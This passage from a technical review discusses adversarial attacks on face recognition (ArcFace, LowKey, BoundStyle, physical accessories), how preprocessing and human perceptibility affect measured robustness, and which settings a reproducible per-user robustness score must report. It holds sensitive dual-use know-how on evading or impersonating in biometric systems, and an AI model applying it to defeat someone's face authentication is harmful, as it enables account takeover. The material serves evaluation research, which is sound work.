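Croft and colleagues tested how preprocessing affects attacks while keeping the network fixed. They altered 3,000 photos of 300 celebrities using three attacks on ArcFace, at ℓ∞ budgets of 8 or 12, and tried seven face detectors. The attacks succeeded 99% to 100% of the time when the attack and the recognition system used the same detector. With different detectors, the success rate dropped as low as 22%, because the detectors drew quite different boxes around the face.

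Parlayıcı and colleagues found much less sensitivity to the face detector than Croft and colleagues did. When they replaced their detector with another, the momentum attack's success rate rose from 24.4% to 25.2%. The two results are compatible because Croft and colleagues only cropped the faces, while Parlayıcı and colleagues used five-point alignment, which moves the eyes, nose and mouth to the same positions whichever detector finds them.

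In Croft and colleagues' experiments, the resizing method made little difference, with one exception that their summary omits. When the momentum attack used nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies single pixels without averaging, the altered photos kept a cosine similarity of 0.87 to 0.99 with the originals, so the attack barely worked.

An attack can also move the box that the detector draws around the face. For LowKey, the tool for altering photos before posting them, Croft and colleagues found an average cosine similarity between altered and original photos of −0.58 when they kept the original box and −0.30 when they reran the detector on the altered photo. Both values are far below any normal threshold, so the decision would usually be the same.

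Even a small shift of this kind can matter for an LPB, because the search stops at the smallest change that works. The final photo is therefore only just past the threshold, and a slightly different crop may move it back. The tester should rerun the detector on every altered photo before deciding whether the attack succeeded. Parlayıcı and colleagues did this and found that the displaced landmarks slightly helped their attacks. They suggest that displacement hindered Croft and colleagues' attacks because those attacks were fitted to the original crop.

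Preprocessing can distort the measurement of ε. To check the size of their changes, Parlayıcı and colleagues subtracted a resized clean photo from the altered one. When they resized the clean photo with the filter used to prepare the attack's input, the largest change was 16 levels, as intended. With another common filter it was 53, because the subtraction also included differences between the two filters' outputs.

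### Equal budgets and visibility

If two users have the same LPB, fooling the system takes equally large changes to their photos in the chosen norm, but people may notice the change on one face and not the other. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal, 2021) asked online workers whether LFW photos had been digitally altered. Eleven workers judged each photo, and the majority answer counted.

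At the same ℓ2 limit of 16, in the study's units, the majority was right about 60% of the time for the Bandits attack and 95% for Square. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the difference comes from how much of the limit each attack used. Bandits stops as soon as it succeeds, and its changes averaged 5.8, compared with 11.6 for Square. The limit is therefore a poor guide to visibility, and the size of the actual change is a better one.

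But the size of a change doesn't fully explain whether it is detected. Bandits changes averaging 6.7 were at the edge of detection, with 54% accuracy, while changes averaging 6.6 from another attack, NES, gave 68%. With about 100 images per attack, chance may account for some of that gap. DSSIM, a more elaborate measure of image similarity, didn't help because it rose almost in step with the ℓ2 size.

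Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues also noticed that changes seemed easier to see on brightly lit faces with a lot of bare skin. They didn't test this formally, but it makes sense, since smooth skin has little texture and hides noise less well than a beard or a shadow does. If so, a clean-shaven person in sunlight and a bearded person indoors could have equal LPBs but very different chances of posting an altered photo without anyone noticing.

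The difference matters mainly at the larger budgets needed to hide from an unknown network, since a change of one or two levels is hard to see on any face. To rank users by how visible the change is, a tester should show people the altered photos and report how often they spot it.

### Edits to age, pose and lighting

A pixel budget is also a poor measure of semantic edits, such as making someone look slightly older or turning their head. These edits alter many pixels by large amounts, yet the result can look like an ordinary photo. Shapira and colleagues' attack, BoundStyle, makes such edits with StyleGAN3, a network that generates faces from lists of numbers. BoundStyle finds the list that reproduces a given photo and then adjusts it. Its budget, β, is the ℓ2 size of that adjustment, so it cannot be converted into pixel levels.

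On LFW, seven undefended networks still recognised 90% to 95% of the edited photos at β = 1, but only 40% to 53% at β = 3.

To test whether resistance to pixel noise also helps against other attacks, Shapira and colleagues trained a network on semantic edits, with and without additional training on pixel noise. The additional training changed accuracy against BoundStyle by between −1.2 and +0.9 percentage points, or about two of the 216 test pairs. It raised accuracy by up to 9.3 points against DiffPrivate, an attack that seems to mix visible edits with fine noise.

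Both networks' training included semantic edits, so this doesn't directly test a network trained on pixel noise alone. The nearest comparison is a defence trained on small adversarial patches, which raised accuracy against DiffPrivate on LFW by up to 16.7 points but made BoundStyle more effective in most tests. Together these results are good evidence that a network can improve against one kind of change without improving against the other. The study reports only averages over pairs, so it is unknown whether the same users rank as robust against both kinds.

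A large semantic edit may also turn the face into someone else's. In one test, 181 participants recognised about 85% of unaltered pairs as the same person, but only 65% at β = 1, 48% at β = 2 and 33% at β = 3. When most people think two photos show different people, it is unclear whether a network's rejection is an error. A semantic LPB therefore needs an upper limit on β, based on human judgements, beyond which a result doesn't count as an attack.

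### Glasses, make-up and other physical changes

Worn objects fit a pixel budget even less well. If a dark spectacle frame with a pixel value of 30 covers skin with a value of 200, the ℓ∞ change is 170. A search capped at 16 would exclude it, even though nobody would find the glasses suspicious. Tong and colleagues accordingly treat face accessories and pixel-level changes as separate kinds of perturbation. The share of the face covered would be a more sensible budget for an accessory.

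Researchers who study physical attacks seldom report any minimum change. According to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024), they most commonly report the attack success rate, which can miss partial effects, as it does for pixel noise. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), researchers photographed people with patterns on their faces, in five poses and at two distances. The patterns moved the typical similarity score well towards the threshold but didn't always move it across. A physical change also has to work across different poses and lighting, and Li and colleagues' experiments with several photos at once suggest that this takes a much larger perturbation.

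Three of the LPB poster's four authors had already questioned how much digital robustness contributes to security, in work with Sander Joos. In *Adversarial Robustness is Not Enough*, Joos, Van Hamme and colleagues (2022) evaluated adversarial training and another defence for face authentication and concluded that neither produced a secure system. One reason is that the defences address changes to the digital image, while the realistic threat is an object added to the scene in front of the camera. They also point out that an attacker who can already alter the digital input doesn't need an adversarial perturbation to impersonate someone.

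This objection is strongest for impersonation LPBs, which measure how sensitive a network is but give little information about how an account takeover would happen in practice. It is weaker for people who alter their own photos for privacy, because they control the digital file. For them, the white-box setting and the missing image processing are bigger limitations than the digital perturbation.

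### What a published score must state

Garofalo and colleagues don't give the threshold values, pixel scale, image processing, search settings or number of photos per user, so another group couldn't reproduce a particular user's score from the poster. A reproducible user-level LPB needs all of the following:

| Setting | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Architecture, training data and the exact released weights |
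| Threshold | Value, distance or similarity scale, the rule for choosing it, and the FAR it gives with the same image processing; any individual thresholds |
| Reference photos | The clean version of the attacked photo or another photo of the person, and how the tester chose it; for impersonation, the list of targets |
| Image processing | Detector, alignment template, crop size and resizing filter; whether the attack changes the photo or the crop; whether detection runs again afterwards, and how a photo with no detected face counts |
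| Norm and scale | ℓ∞, ℓ2 or normalised ℓ2; pixel values from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1; whether the altered values are whole numbers; for other kinds of change, the unit of the budget |
| Attack | Dodging or impersonation, method, number and size of steps, starting point, restarts and random seeds |
| Search settings | First budget, increment or doubling, number of halvings and cap; whether the score is the budget allowed or the size of the change found |
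| Aggregation | Number of photos or pairs per user; mean, minimum or quantile; treatment of zeros and of photos that survive every budget up to the cap |
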